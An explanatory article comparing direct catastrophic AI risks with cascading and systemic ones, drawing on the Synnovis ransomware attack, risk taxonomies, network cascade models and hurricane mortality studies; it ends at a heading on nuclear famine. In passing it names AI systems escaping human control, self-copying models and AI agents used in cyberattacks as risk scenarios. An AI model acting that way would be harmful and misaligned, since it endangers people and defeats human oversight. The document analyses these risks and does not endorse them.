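# Systemic and cascading risks from AI compared with direct catastrophic risks

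## What separates a direct harm from a cascading one?

A direct catastrophic risk from AI is the risk that a single event does enormous damage by itself. For example, terrorists might release a pathogen that an AI system helped them design, or an AI system might escape human control and cause mass deaths. In a cascading or systemic risk, a modest failure spreads through systems that depend on one another, or small harms build up over years until an institution or an economy stops working. Researchers and governments disagree about which kind of risk deserves more worry, partly because different groups use "systemic", "structural" and "catastrophic" to mean different things.

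### An attack on a blood laboratory

On 3 June 2024 a Russia-based criminal group called Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England, own Synnovis jointly with the company SYNLAB, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). Qilin used ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that the criminals can demand payment. Accounts of the attack from the health service and the press mention no AI. In the hypothetical version used here, Qilin also used an AI system to find its way in.

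That supposition is modest by the standards of late 2026. In November, Amazon reported that hackers linked to China had used autonomous AI agents to find and exploit an unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a medical imaging software package (Kovacs, 2026, *Amazon*, SecurityWeek). Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes one person breaking into the websites of more than 100 companies. In a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security firm Semperis, 84% of the ransomware victims said the attackers had used AI (CBS News, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*). The survey figure is weaker evidence, since Semperis sells security and victims can only partly know what tools an intruder used.

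The attackers first made Synnovis's IT systems unusable and stole patient records. This cost Synnovis an estimated £32.7 million, according to a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience* (2025). The disruption then spread to hospitals. The two worst-hit trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. They also could no longer cross-match blood (check a donor's blood against the patient's before a transfusion), so doctors used O-type blood instead, which is safe for everyone.

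That substitution spread the problem beyond London. Seven weeks after the attack, national stocks of O-negative blood had fallen to 1.6 days' supply, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *NHS calls national blood shortage amber alert* (2024) asked hospitals to keep O-type blood for essential cases. The agency blamed the extra demand from the affected hospitals and many unfilled appointments at its donor centers.

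At least one patient died. The King's College Hospital trust investigated the death and found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result that the ransomware attack had delayed, according to BBC News' *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025). The Health Service Journal counted nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patient care suffered in 170 of them, including one case of severe harm and 14 of moderate harm.

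### The terms

*Direct harm* is the harm an event does itself, before other systems fail or react because of it. In the Synnovis attack, this was the locked machines, the stolen records and the cost of rebuilding. *Secondary harm* follows when the event disrupts something people or other systems depend on. The patient who waited too long for a result suffered secondary harm, because Qilin attacked Synnovis and did not interfere with the patient's treatment directly.

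A *cascade* is a sequence in which each failure helps to cause the next, though other causes may contribute. In the blood shortage, the laboratory's computers went down, cross-matching stopped, demand for O-type blood rose, and the national stock shrank. Empty donor appointments also contributed, and without them the failures might not have spread beyond London.

In a *common-cause failure*, many systems fail together because they share a component or a weakness, without one causing the next to fail. It looks like a cascade from outside. Five NHS trusts and many family doctors had their testing disrupted at about the same time because they all bought from the same laboratory, Synnovis. The disruption then cascaded from those customers to the blood supply, so the incident involved both kinds of failure.

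*Slow accumulation* has no first event that anyone would notice. Thousands of unfilled appointments at donor centers leave a country with low blood stocks, though no single one harms anybody. In this case the low stocks were also a *risk factor*, a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely or worse without being one itself. The opposite is *resilience*, a system's ability to keep working through a shock or recover from it. The hospitals had some resilience because they could fall back on O-type blood and on help from other laboratories. But using O-type blood to keep London's operating theaters open also drained the national reserve, so resilience in one place can pass the strain to another.

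The comparison between the two routes is about *expected harm*, the sum over possible outcomes of probability times size:

$$E[H] = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $h_i$ is the harm it would do. An accident that has a 1-in-100 chance of happening this year and would kill 50,000 people has an expected harm of 500 deaths, the same as a steady problem that is certain to kill 500. Most people don't feel that the two are equal, and there are possible reasons to treat them differently, but the sum gives a common starting point.

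The *amplification factor* is total harm divided by direct harm, so a factor of 3 means that two-thirds of the damage came after the direct harm. In the Synnovis case, whether the factor has a value depends on the unit. The attack directly caused no deaths, so the factor is undefined when harm is counted in deaths. It would have a value in money, but the £32.7 million figure covers only Synnovis and leaves out the cost of the delayed operations.

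### Sorting by trigger and sorting by stage

There are two ways to sort a disaster's harms into direct and cascading, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which kind was worse.

The first way to separate direct from cascading harms is by trigger. If the opening event was itself a catastrophe, every harm that follows from it counts as direct, including deaths years later from hunger or untreated illness. The second way is by stage, which classifies each harm separately. A death caused by something that broke after the event then counts as cascading, even if the event was a catastrophe.

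Sorting harms by trigger and sorting them by stage can classify the same deaths differently. In an engineered pandemic, some people die of the infection. Others die because hospitals have no beds left for heart attack patients, or because so many drivers and farm workers are sick that food runs short. All of these deaths belong to a direct catastrophe by trigger, but the second group is secondary by stage, and it could be the larger group. The Synnovis attack is entirely a cascade by trigger, since a ransomware attack on one company is not a catastrophe, but the ruined IT systems still count as direct harm by stage. Anyone who claims that most AI risk is direct or cascading therefore has to say which rule they used, because the two rules can give opposite answers for the same set of scenarios.

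The stage rule is awkward to apply to pandemics. Each infection causes the next, so a strict reader could call the whole pandemic a cascade. It seems better to say that a cascade begins when a different system fails, such as when a hospital runs out of beds, and to count the spread of infection as part of the pathogen's direct harm.

The trigger rule is hard to apply when harm accumulates, because there is no trigger to inspect. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this build-up of smaller disruptions an "accumulative" pathway to catastrophe, as distinct from a "decisive" pathway through one overwhelming event. The rule also needs a threshold for what counts as a catastrophe, and thresholds vary widely. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, set theirs at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, or about 800 million people. They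 reserve *existential* for outcomes, such as extinction, from which humanity could never recover its potential. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

The words "single incident" in the California law apply the trigger rule, which excludes slow harms. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a comparison of that law with the EU's AI Act. The comparison found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold.

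### What the existing schemes sort

Three widely used classifications look as though they ought to settle the matter. None of them sorts by trigger or by stage.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that the usual division of risks into *misuse*, where people use AI unethically, and *accident*, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, considers only the last step in a causal chain. They add a third perspective, *structure*, which covers how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, and how those incentives shape the technology in turn. Changing the behavior of one person, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, could greatly reduce the chance of harm from misuse or accident, but would leave a structural risk about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why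 the slope got so steep than what set the snow moving.

Their example is a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. The accident had a structural cause. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

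The scheme's categories also overlap here. If competition contributes to accidents, it also contributes to a good deal of misuse, and nearly every risk has structural causes. One could reserve the label "structural" for risks in which such causes are especially important, but *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this category would have vague boundaries. More importantly here, structure concerns what comes before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is AI that helps one state track another's missiles and submarines, so that both feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. The cause is structural, but the result would be a nuclear war, which is about as direct as a catastrophe can be.

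The second scheme comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. The report divides the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different tasks) into *malicious use*, *malfunctions* and *systemic risks*. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological weapons, and malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on the labor market and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Most of these effects build up slowly. The scheme has no separate category for cascades, so an AI-assisted attack on a laboratory would count as malicious use however many patients it later harmed.

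Grey and Segerie use a similar scheme but divide the risks differently. They list cascading failures across connected infrastructure as systemic but keep cyberattacks under misuse, so an attack that sets off such a failure belongs in both categories. They accept this overlap and say that most real risks will combine categories.

The third scheme comes from a survey of academic literature. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) narrows 1,781 documents to 86 and draws from them 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. It calls all 13 "systemic", although "control" includes rogue AI and "warfare" includes biological and nuclear weapons. The paper does not assess how plausible any of the risks are, so the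 length of the list is no evidence about expected harm.

Putting the same five scenarios through each scheme shows the mismatch. The placements are an application of each scheme's definitions.

| Scenario | By trigger | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Bengio and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an AI-designed pathogen | direct | misuse | malicious use | warfare |
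| An AI system escapes control and kills many people | direct | accident | malfunction | control |
| AI-assisted ransomware stops a blood laboratory | cascading | misuse | malicious use | security |
| AI surveillance of submarines tempts a state into a nuclear first strike | direct | structure | no heading of its own | security or warfare |
| Automation slowly removes paid work | accumulating | structure | systemic | economy |

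The categories "misuse" and "malicious use" each include both a direct catastrophe and a cascade, so adding up the risks under "structure" or "systemic" in any of these schemes would not give the share of expected harm that comes from cascades.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The word "systemic" causes the most confusion, because finance used it first and European lawmakers later gave it another meaning. In 2009, the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously damage the wider economy. Connections between institutions are central to this idea because they spread the damage. For example, when one bank fails, its creditors can fail too, and lending can stop for people who never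 dealt with either.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 ties systemic risk to the power of the model. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the European market, either through the model's reach or through negative effects on such things as public health, safety or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from a model to the products that other companies build on it, so a flaw that spreads this way appears in many products at once, which is closer to common-cause failure than to a cascade. Recital 110, a passage in the Act's preamble, does include a cascade among its examples. After a long list that includes weapons development, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves, it ends with an event that sets off a chain reaction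 affecting up to an entire city.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, narrows the list to four systemic risks that developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. The first two are direct catastrophes if classified by their trigger. Cyberattacks could be direct or cascading, depending on the target, and large-scale manipulation could do its harm slowly. A European regulator who prioritizes systemic risk may therefore be prioritizing a direct catastrophe such as a bioweapons attack.

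Bengio and colleagues note the conflict between the legal and financial meanings of "systemic risk" in a footnote and use a third, risks that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The financial meaning is the useful one for comparing direct with cascading harm. It defines systemic risk as risk that arises from how the parts of a system are connected and that can impair the whole. If many small banks bought the same simple trading program and it made them all sell at once, a central banker would consider that a systemic risk, but it probably wouldn't be one under the AI Act, because no high-impact general-purpose model was involved.

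## How does a small failure spread through a network?

The effects of the Synnovis attack spread because hospitals depended on the laboratory, and then because those hospitals put extra load on the national blood stock. Network researchers model these two processes separately. Their mathematical models, many designed with power grids in mind, show when a cascade dies out and when it spreads through a whole system. They also show how the average harm from cascades can be large even though nearly every cascade on record was small.

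### The branching model

The simplest model ignores the shape of the network. One component fails, and each failure causes $R$ further failures on average. The first failure therefore leads to $R$ failures at the next stage, $R^2$ at the one after, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the stages shrink and the average total is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

That gives 2 failures at $R = 0.5$, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. If every failure does equal harm, this total is also the amplification factor. Above $R = 1$, a cascade can still die out by chance, but often grows until nothing is left to fail.

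The expected number of failures rises very steeply as $R$ approaches 1, so uncertainty about $R$ raises the expected total. Someone who thinks $R$ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.99 should expect 55 failures, the average of 10 and 100. Using the average $R$, 0.945, would give only 18.

The average also hides how unequal the cascades are. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, give an approximate formula for the probability of a cascade with exactly $s$ failures:

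$$P(s) \propto s^{-1.5}\, e^{-s/s_0}, \qquad s_0 = \frac{1}{R - 1 - \ln R}$$

The first factor is a power law, which falls slowly as $s$ grows. The second factor cuts it off at sizes around $s_0$, which is about 5 at $R = 0.5$, 187 at $R = 0.9$ and 20,000 at $R = 0.99$. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very large values remain this likely.

If each failure causes an average of $R = 0.99$ others, and that number follows a Poisson distribution (the usual choice for counts of independent rare events), just over half of all cascades stop after one or two failures. About one in 60 exceeds 1,000 failures, and these account for roughly three-quarters of the average cascade size of 100. An operator who has seen 40 cascades has about an even chance of never having seen one that large. In that case, the average in the operator's records would be around 25, a quarter of the true figure,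 even if the records were accurate. At $R = 0.5$, large cascades are too rare to affect the average much, so a short record gives a decent estimate.

Real blackouts have heavy tails. Dobson and colleagues list power-law exponents between −1.3 and −2.0 for North America, and between −1.6 and −1.9 for Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. Suppose the cost of a blackout is proportional to its size. At an exponent of −2, blackouts of size 100 to 1,000 contribute as much expected cost as those of size 10 to 100. At −1.5, each tenfold step up in size contributes about three times as much as the one before, until the size of the grid sets a limit. If failures were independent, the probability of a blackout would fall exponentially with its size, and large blackouts would add almost nothing to the expected cost.

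Researchers can measure $R$ directly from outage records. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events in electric power transmission systems*, studied 8,864 automatic transmission line outages recorded over ten years by one North American utility. They treated outages more than an hour apart as separate cascades, and outages more than a minute apart within a cascade as separate stages. The average $R$ was 0.29, or about 1.4 outages in total for each initial one. But $R$ rose from 0.18 at the first stage to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 at the next three, then leveled off at roughly 0.75, because each outage weakens the grid. At that level, a line lost late in a cascade leads to about four outages, counting itself. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data*, found the same increase by counting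 how many stages each cascade lasted.

Dobson and Carreras grouped the outages by time and ignored their causes, so two lines that the same storm brought down ten minutes apart would count as a cascade, although they are a common-cause failure. That would push $R$ up. The number of lines lost per cascade also had a much steeper exponent, about −2.8, at which small cascades account for most of the lines lost. Large cascades could still account for most of the energy not delivered, because most of these outages cut off nobody's power.

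### Thresholds

In the branching model, each failure has an independent chance of causing more. In many systems, though, a component can cope with one failed neighbor but not with several. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) represents such a system as nodes (the components) joined by links. A node fails once the share of its neighbors that have failed reaches a threshold.

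A manufacturer that has to stop work if at least 18% of its suppliers fail will stop if it loses one of five suppliers (20%), but keep running if it loses one of six (17%). Watts calls a node "vulnerable" if a single failed neighbor is enough to make it fail.

One failure can set off a very large cascade only if the vulnerable nodes link up with each other across the network. For a random network, the condition is

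$$\sum_k k(k-1)\,\rho_k\, p_k > z$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of nodes with $k$ links, $\rho_k$ is the probability that a node with $k$ links is vulnerable, and $z$ is the average number of links. The factor $k(k-1)$ grows with the number of links, while $\rho_k$ shrinks because each neighbor has less influence on a node that has more of them. Large cascades are therefore possible only when the average number of links is within a certain range, which runs from about one to about six for a threshold of 18%. Below this range the network is too fragmented for a failure to spread far, and above it most nodes have too many neighbors for one neighbor's failure to make them fail.

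At the sparse edge of the window, cascade sizes follow a power law with the same exponent as in the branching model, −1.5. Near the dense edge, almost every cascade stops immediately, but a very rare one spreads to nearly the whole network. One of the 1,000 trials Watts ran there produced a giant cascade, from a starting failure that looked like all the others. Once the vulnerable nodes had failed, the sturdier ones had several failed neighbors each, so they failed too.

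Expected harm is harder to estimate near the dense edge than under a power law. Under a power law, occasional medium-sized cascades give some idea of what large ones would be like. Near the dense edge there are hardly any medium-sized cascades, so the system looks stable until it collapses. Watts had too little data to say which real systems follow which pattern.

### Overload

A different mechanism operates when a failed node's work moves to other nodes. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, assumed that every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. The load on a node is the number of shortest paths that pass through it, and its capacity is its initial load plus a margin:

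$$C_j = (1 + \alpha)\, L_j$$

$L_j$ is the initial load on node $j$, $C_j$ is its capacity, and $\alpha$ is the spare capacity as a fraction of the initial load, so $\alpha = 0.2$ means that each node can carry 20% more than it normally does. When a node fails, traffic takes new shortest paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

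Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had very many links. A random failure usually did little, because most nodes carried little traffic. When every node had 20% spare capacity, removing the busiest one disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when capacity was double the normal load, removing it shrank the largest connected part of the network by more than 20%. Networks in which every node had exactly three links had no cascade, even with 5% spare capacity. On a map of the western US power grid, with 4,941 nodes, losing one very busy node cut the largest connected part to less than half its original size, even when capacity was double the normal load.

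Where the first failure happens can therefore matter more than its size. Accident records may thus be a poor guide to deliberate attacks, since bad weather mostly strikes unimportant nodes and an attacker can choose an important one. Damage can also spread far from where it began. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures*, a 2015 paper that used a version of the same model with 50% spare capacity, describes a "strongly nonlocal" cascade, so protecting only the neighbors of a failed line may not contain the damage.

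### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modeled this mutual dependence with two random networks, A and B. Each node in A is paired with one node in B. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the giant component of its own network, the connected cluster that contains a sizable share of all the nodes.

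The cascade goes back and forth between the two networks. A shock destroys some nodes in A, and their partners in B fail. These losses cut other nodes off from the giant component, so those nodes fail too, followed by their partners in the other network. The process ends either with a smaller cluster that works in both networks or with no working cluster.

For a single random network, the share of nodes still working at the end is the solution of

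$$P = p\,(1 - e^{-kP})$$

For two fully coupled networks it is the solution of

$$P = p\,(1 - e^{-kP})^2$$

In both equations, $p$ is the share of nodes that survive the first shock, $k$ is the average number of links per node within a network, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), and $P$ is the share still working after the cascade ends. $e^{-kP}$ is the probability that none of a node's links leads to the working cluster, so $1 - e^{-kP}$ is the probability that at least one does. In the coupled case, $1 - e^{-kP}$ is squared because a node needs such a link in A and its partner needs one in B.

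With an average of four links, the single network loses its giant component when fewer than $1/k$ of its nodes, or 25%, survive the shock. The coupled pair collapses below about $2.455/k$, or 61%. Solving the two equations for $k = 4$ gives these values:

| Survive the first shock | Still working, single network | Still working, two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
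| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The single network breaks down gradually, while the coupled pair drops from 37% working to zero when another 1% of nodes fail. Physicists call the gradual change a second-order transition and the abrupt change a first-order transition.

When $k = 4$ in this model, the first shock has to destroy about 39% of a network to bring everything down. That loss is already a disaster, and if harm is measured as the share of nodes lost, the amplification factor never goes above about 2.6. People often cite the model as proof that a small failure can destroy everything, which is misleading for $k = 4$. A small failure is enough only if the networks are sparse, with $k$ barely above 2.46, or if earlier damage has brought them close to the threshold.

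Adding more networks makes the system much more fragile. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues showed in *Robustness of a Network of Networks* (2010) that for $n$ coupled networks the square in the equation becomes an $n$th power. With four links per node, three coupled networks collapse if fewer than about 77% of nodes survive the shock, and six coupled networks collapse after losing a single node.

A small failure can also bring down a whole network because of where it happens. The equations above place nodes at random, but real infrastructure has physical locations. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) models networks laid out as grids, with partners a moderate distance apart. It describes a state in which the system keeps running unless all the nodes inside a circle of a certain radius fail. If they do, the damage spreads until nothing works.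 The critical radius does not depend on the size of the network, so in a large network the initial damage can be a tiny fraction of the whole.

The branching model's ratio, the number of failures each failure causes, can also be tracked in the interdependence model. Zhou, Bashan and colleagues (2018) did this for collapsing coupled networks in *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks*. The ratio began below 1, stayed near 1 for a long time while the damage grew slowly, and rose above 1 only at the end. In *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, a review of the field, Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) suggest that a few repairs during the slow middle stage might be enough to stop the collapse.

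### Do more links help or hurt?

How a small failure spreads depends on the type of link and the size of the shock. In 2015 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi argued that dense connections in financial networks absorb small shocks and spread large ones. Suppose a failed bank cannot repay $100 million, and each of its lenders can absorb a loss of $10 million. If it borrowed equally from five banks, each loses $20 million and all five fail. If it borrowed equally from 20, each loses $5 million and none fails. But if the bad debt is $300 million, the 20 lenders lose $15 million each and all fail, whereas borrowing from five banks would have brought down only those five at first.

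In the coupled networks, links within a network give each node more ways to stay connected, so raising $k$ from 4 to 8 lowers the collapse threshold from 61% to 31%. Dependency links between networks add ways for a node to fail, so removing some of them helps. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reports that the collapse becomes gradual again if most nodes can run without a partner, for example because a server has its own battery. This may not hold for real infrastructure. Valdez and colleagues report that for grids laid out in space with partners chosen at random, any amount of dependency leaves the collapse abrupt.

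Coupling also reverses the usual advice about well-connected nodes, or hubs. Hubs hold a single network together when failures are random, because a random failure rarely hits one. In a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two links, and the hub fails when that node fails. Backup supplies therefore do more good at hubs than at randomly chosen nodes.

### Operators who respond

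So far the network has stayed fixed while failures spread. Real operators reroute traffic, disconnect equipment and, over the years, build more capacity.

Deliberately switching off parts of a network during a cascade can save the rest. Valdez and colleagues describe simulations in which operators removed the least loaded nodes right after the first failure. Those nodes added traffic to the network but carried little for other nodes, and removing the right number of them left the largest working network. Grid operators can also split a grid into separate islands so that a failure in one does not reach the others. But withdrawal doesn't always help. In Watts's threshold model, a node that withdraws to protect itself has the same effect on the nodes that relied on it as a node that fails.

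Over years, operators' responses to failures may change $R$. Dobson and colleagues argue that while blackouts are rare, utilities save money by running the power grid closer to its limits, so margins shrink as demand grows. Once blackouts become common, utilities upgrade the grid and the margins recover. They conjecture that these pressures balance near the critical point, around $R = 1$, where large cascades dominate the expected harm. This tendency to settle near a critical point is called self-organized criticality. The standard example is a sandpile, which keeps returning to the slope at which avalanches of every size occur as grains fall on it.

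The group tested the idea in a simulation called OPA, named after Oak Ridge, the research consortium PSERC and Alaska. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system blackouts* (2020) uses a version in which random line failures and overloads spread within a day. Demand also rises a little every day, and the simulated utility improves lines and adds generating capacity when the margin gets too small. In the group's earlier runs, these slower changes were enough to bring the grid to a critical point. The group also found that an upgrade that reduces the number of blackouts at first can lead to more large ones later.

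Some evidence suggests that real grids do this. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) analyzed 15 years of North American blackouts and found heavy tails and moderate correlations over long periods. A sandpile model gave results of the same form. They concluded only that the data "seem consistent with" self-organized criticality. The comparison supports little more than that, because other processes also produce heavy tails.

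Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026) propose one such process in *Heavy Tails in Dynamic Flow Networks*. City sizes have a heavy tail, so demand for electricity does too, and they prove that under fairly general conditions the sizes of overload cascades have a heavy tail as a result. The largest cascades usually happen when one node is far bigger than the rest. This process doesn't require the grid to drift towards a critical point. The two explanations have different consequences for a utility deciding whether to upgrade. If the grid drifts back to criticality, growing demand gradually uses up the benefit of the upgrade. If the tail comes from city sizes, an upgrade reduces the frequency of large cascades by some factor but generally doesn't change the tail's exponent, so extreme events remain possible.

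The measured values of $R$ are weak evidence against criticality. The value late in a cascade, 0.75, is well short of 1, but the data come from a single utility, whose records could miss outages that spread into a neighbor's territory. Even if the conjecture is right, large blackouts may be preventable. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) supports the conjecture with a model, but in that model proactive maintenance, as opposed to repairs after a failure, suppressed large blackouts.

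### Recovery and hysteresis

In most of these models, failed nodes never recover. Valdez and colleagues describe one in which a node fails at random or when too few of its neighbors are active, then recovers after a while. Such a system can show hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. A network that collapsed when conditions got slightly worse may stay down until they are considerably better than they were just before the collapse, because each recovering node has too few working neighbors to support it. A finite network can also flip back and forth between mostly working and mostly failed.

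Gross and colleagues produced the same effect in a physical experiment. They report that nobody could test the theory on real infrastructure because researchers cannot control it. Instead, they stacked two superconducting networks, separated by a material that conducts heat but not electricity. A superconductor stops superconducting when it gets too warm, so a hot spot in one layer could cause failures in the other. Each layer alone changed state gradually as the temperature rose, but together they changed abruptly and showed hysteresis. The experiment demonstrates that the mechanism can exist in a physical system, though a power grid is a very different system.

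Hysteresis matters for expected harm because the harm from an outage depends on its length as well as its size. In the branching model, two cascades that disable the same number of nodes count as equal, even if one lasts an hour and the other a year.

### Limits of the models

Valdez and colleagues acknowledge that physicists' models show how a system might behave but do not predict the behavior of a particular system as precisely as an engineer would want. They single out the interdependence model, which several of them helped to develop. It assumes that any part cut off from the giant component stops working, but an isolated section of a real grid can keep supplying power if it has its own generators. Splitting a grid into islands stops some cascades in practice, but in the model it would be part of the damage.

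Models of how failures spread also disagree. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared topological measures, which use only the map of nodes and links, with a simulation of how electricity flows and overloads lines. They ran both on 40 areas of the eastern US grid and on a standard test grid. The measures and the simulation showed some similar trends when averaged over many runs. But across individual runs in the 40 areas, the correlation between one topological measure, the share of generator connections lost, and the size of the simulated blackout was only 0.477, and only 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that broke fewer than 10% of those connections caused very large blackouts.

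The choice of model also changed which nodes seemed most worth protecting. Attacks on nodes that lie on many shortest paths did the most damage as measured by path lengths, while attacks on the nodes with the most links did the most as measured by lost connections. In the electrical simulation, the worst attack was on the nodes carrying the most power. Removing ten of them caused an average blackout of 72%, compared with 20% for ten random nodes. Other researchers had argued in an earlier paper that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do the most damage, and the paper drew attention from the government and the press. In the simulation by Hines and colleagues, such attacks caused an average blackout of only 5%. Their simulation is more realistic than a map, but it still simplifies the physics and the behavior of grid operators.

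A small programming choice in a grid model can change the estimated risk of rare, very large blackouts. Valdez and colleagues compare models that remove one overloaded line at a time with models that remove all overloaded lines at once. The first kind produces blackouts of every size, following a power law, while the second produces mostly small blackouts and a few enormous ones.

The plain branching model fits the data better than its simplicity would suggest. When Dobson and Carreras let $R$ rise from stage to stage as it had in the utility's records, the model closely reproduced the observed distribution of line outages. It can also estimate how many more lines will fail after, for example, five have failed, but not which ones. Both uses require a measured value of $R$, which Dobson and Carreras could get from ten years of timed outage records.

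## How much of the harm in past disasters came after the first event?

Nobody can measure $R$ for most kinds of disaster, because few systems have outage records as good as a power grid's. The amplification factor is easier to estimate because it is just total harm divided by direct harm. Published figures allow a rough calculation for hurricanes, cyberattacks, a financial crisis and a hypothetical nuclear war. The results range from just below 1 to several hundred, and they depend heavily on which harm counts as direct and the period over which harm is counted.

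### Deaths after hurricanes

The largest measured factor comes from *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States* (Young and Hsiang, 2024), which covers all 501 hurricanes and tropical storms that affected the contiguous United States from 1930 to 2015. Official counts of direct deaths, such as drownings in floodwater, average 24 per storm. Young and Hsiang estimated total deaths from changes in each state's monthly death rate over the 20 years after a storm. They separated the overlapping effects of successive storms and accounted for seasons, temperature, long-run trends in each state and nationwide shocks such as flu.

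Death rates stayed above the expected level for 172 months (just over 14 years) after a storm. The average storm led to between 7,170 and 11,430 excess deaths, depending on the statistical model, or 300 to 480 times the official count. A storm added only about 13 deaths a month in a state, which helps explain why nobody had noticed the increase.

On the curve that Young and Hsiang fitted, only about 6% of these deaths fall in the first year after landfall, and the monthly toll peaks nearly six years after it. Of the infants who died, 99% died more than 21 months after the storm, so they had not yet been conceived when it struck and any harm it did them was secondary.

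The cause of these deaths is unknown. Young and Hsiang offer five hypotheses: families spend their savings on repairs instead of healthcare, younger relatives move away, governments cut health budgets to pay for rebuilding, floods spread pollution or disease, and stress damages people's health. Death certificates don't help much, because most of the excess deaths are recorded in a mixed category that includes diabetes and suicide. The result is therefore evidence of secondary harm, but nobody has traced the steps that led to the deaths, so it isn't evidence of any particular cascade.

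There are reasons to doubt the size of the effect, which implies that storms account for 13% of all deaths in Florida and a quarter of infant deaths across the contiguous US. Young and Hsiang write that they first suspected a calculation error. When they shuffled the storm records in four different ways, the effect disappeared each time, as it should if the storms were the cause. In the published peer reviews of *Mortality Caused by Tropical Cyclones in the United States* (2024), one referee objected that storms do not strike at random and that a statewide average of wind speed is a crude measure of who was exposed. Another thought the estimate was, if anything, modest. The standard error is also large, giving a 95% range from about one-third to five-thirds of the central estimate, though even the bottom of that range would be about 100 times the official count.

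*Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* (Parks, Kontis and colleagues, 2023) found much smaller factors. It used 40.7 million death records from 1988 to 2019 and counted excess deaths only in the month of a storm and the month after. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, it estimated 1,491 deaths against an official 1,170, a factor of 1.3. For Irma in 2017, it estimated about 1,200 against 97, a factor of 12, although the uncertainty range includes zero. For Andrew in 1992, it estimated 40 deaths in Florida against an official 44. A factor below 1 is possible because excess deaths are a net figure, and some of the people Andrew killed may have been close to death already.

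The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. About 1% of the deaths Young and Hsiang estimate occur in the first two months. That is roughly 70 to 115 per storm, or three to five times the official count, which is within the range Parks and colleagues found for single storms. Young and Hsiang's total is several hundred times the official count because of deaths in the following 14 years, and only one study of this kind covers those years.

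Preparation seems to reduce secondary deaths. Young and Hsiang found that the same wind speed led to nearly three times as many deaths in the states that storms hit least often as it did elsewhere. But they found no sign that the death toll per storm had fallen since 1950. They suggest that people could not adapt because they did not know about these deaths.

### Famine after nuclear war

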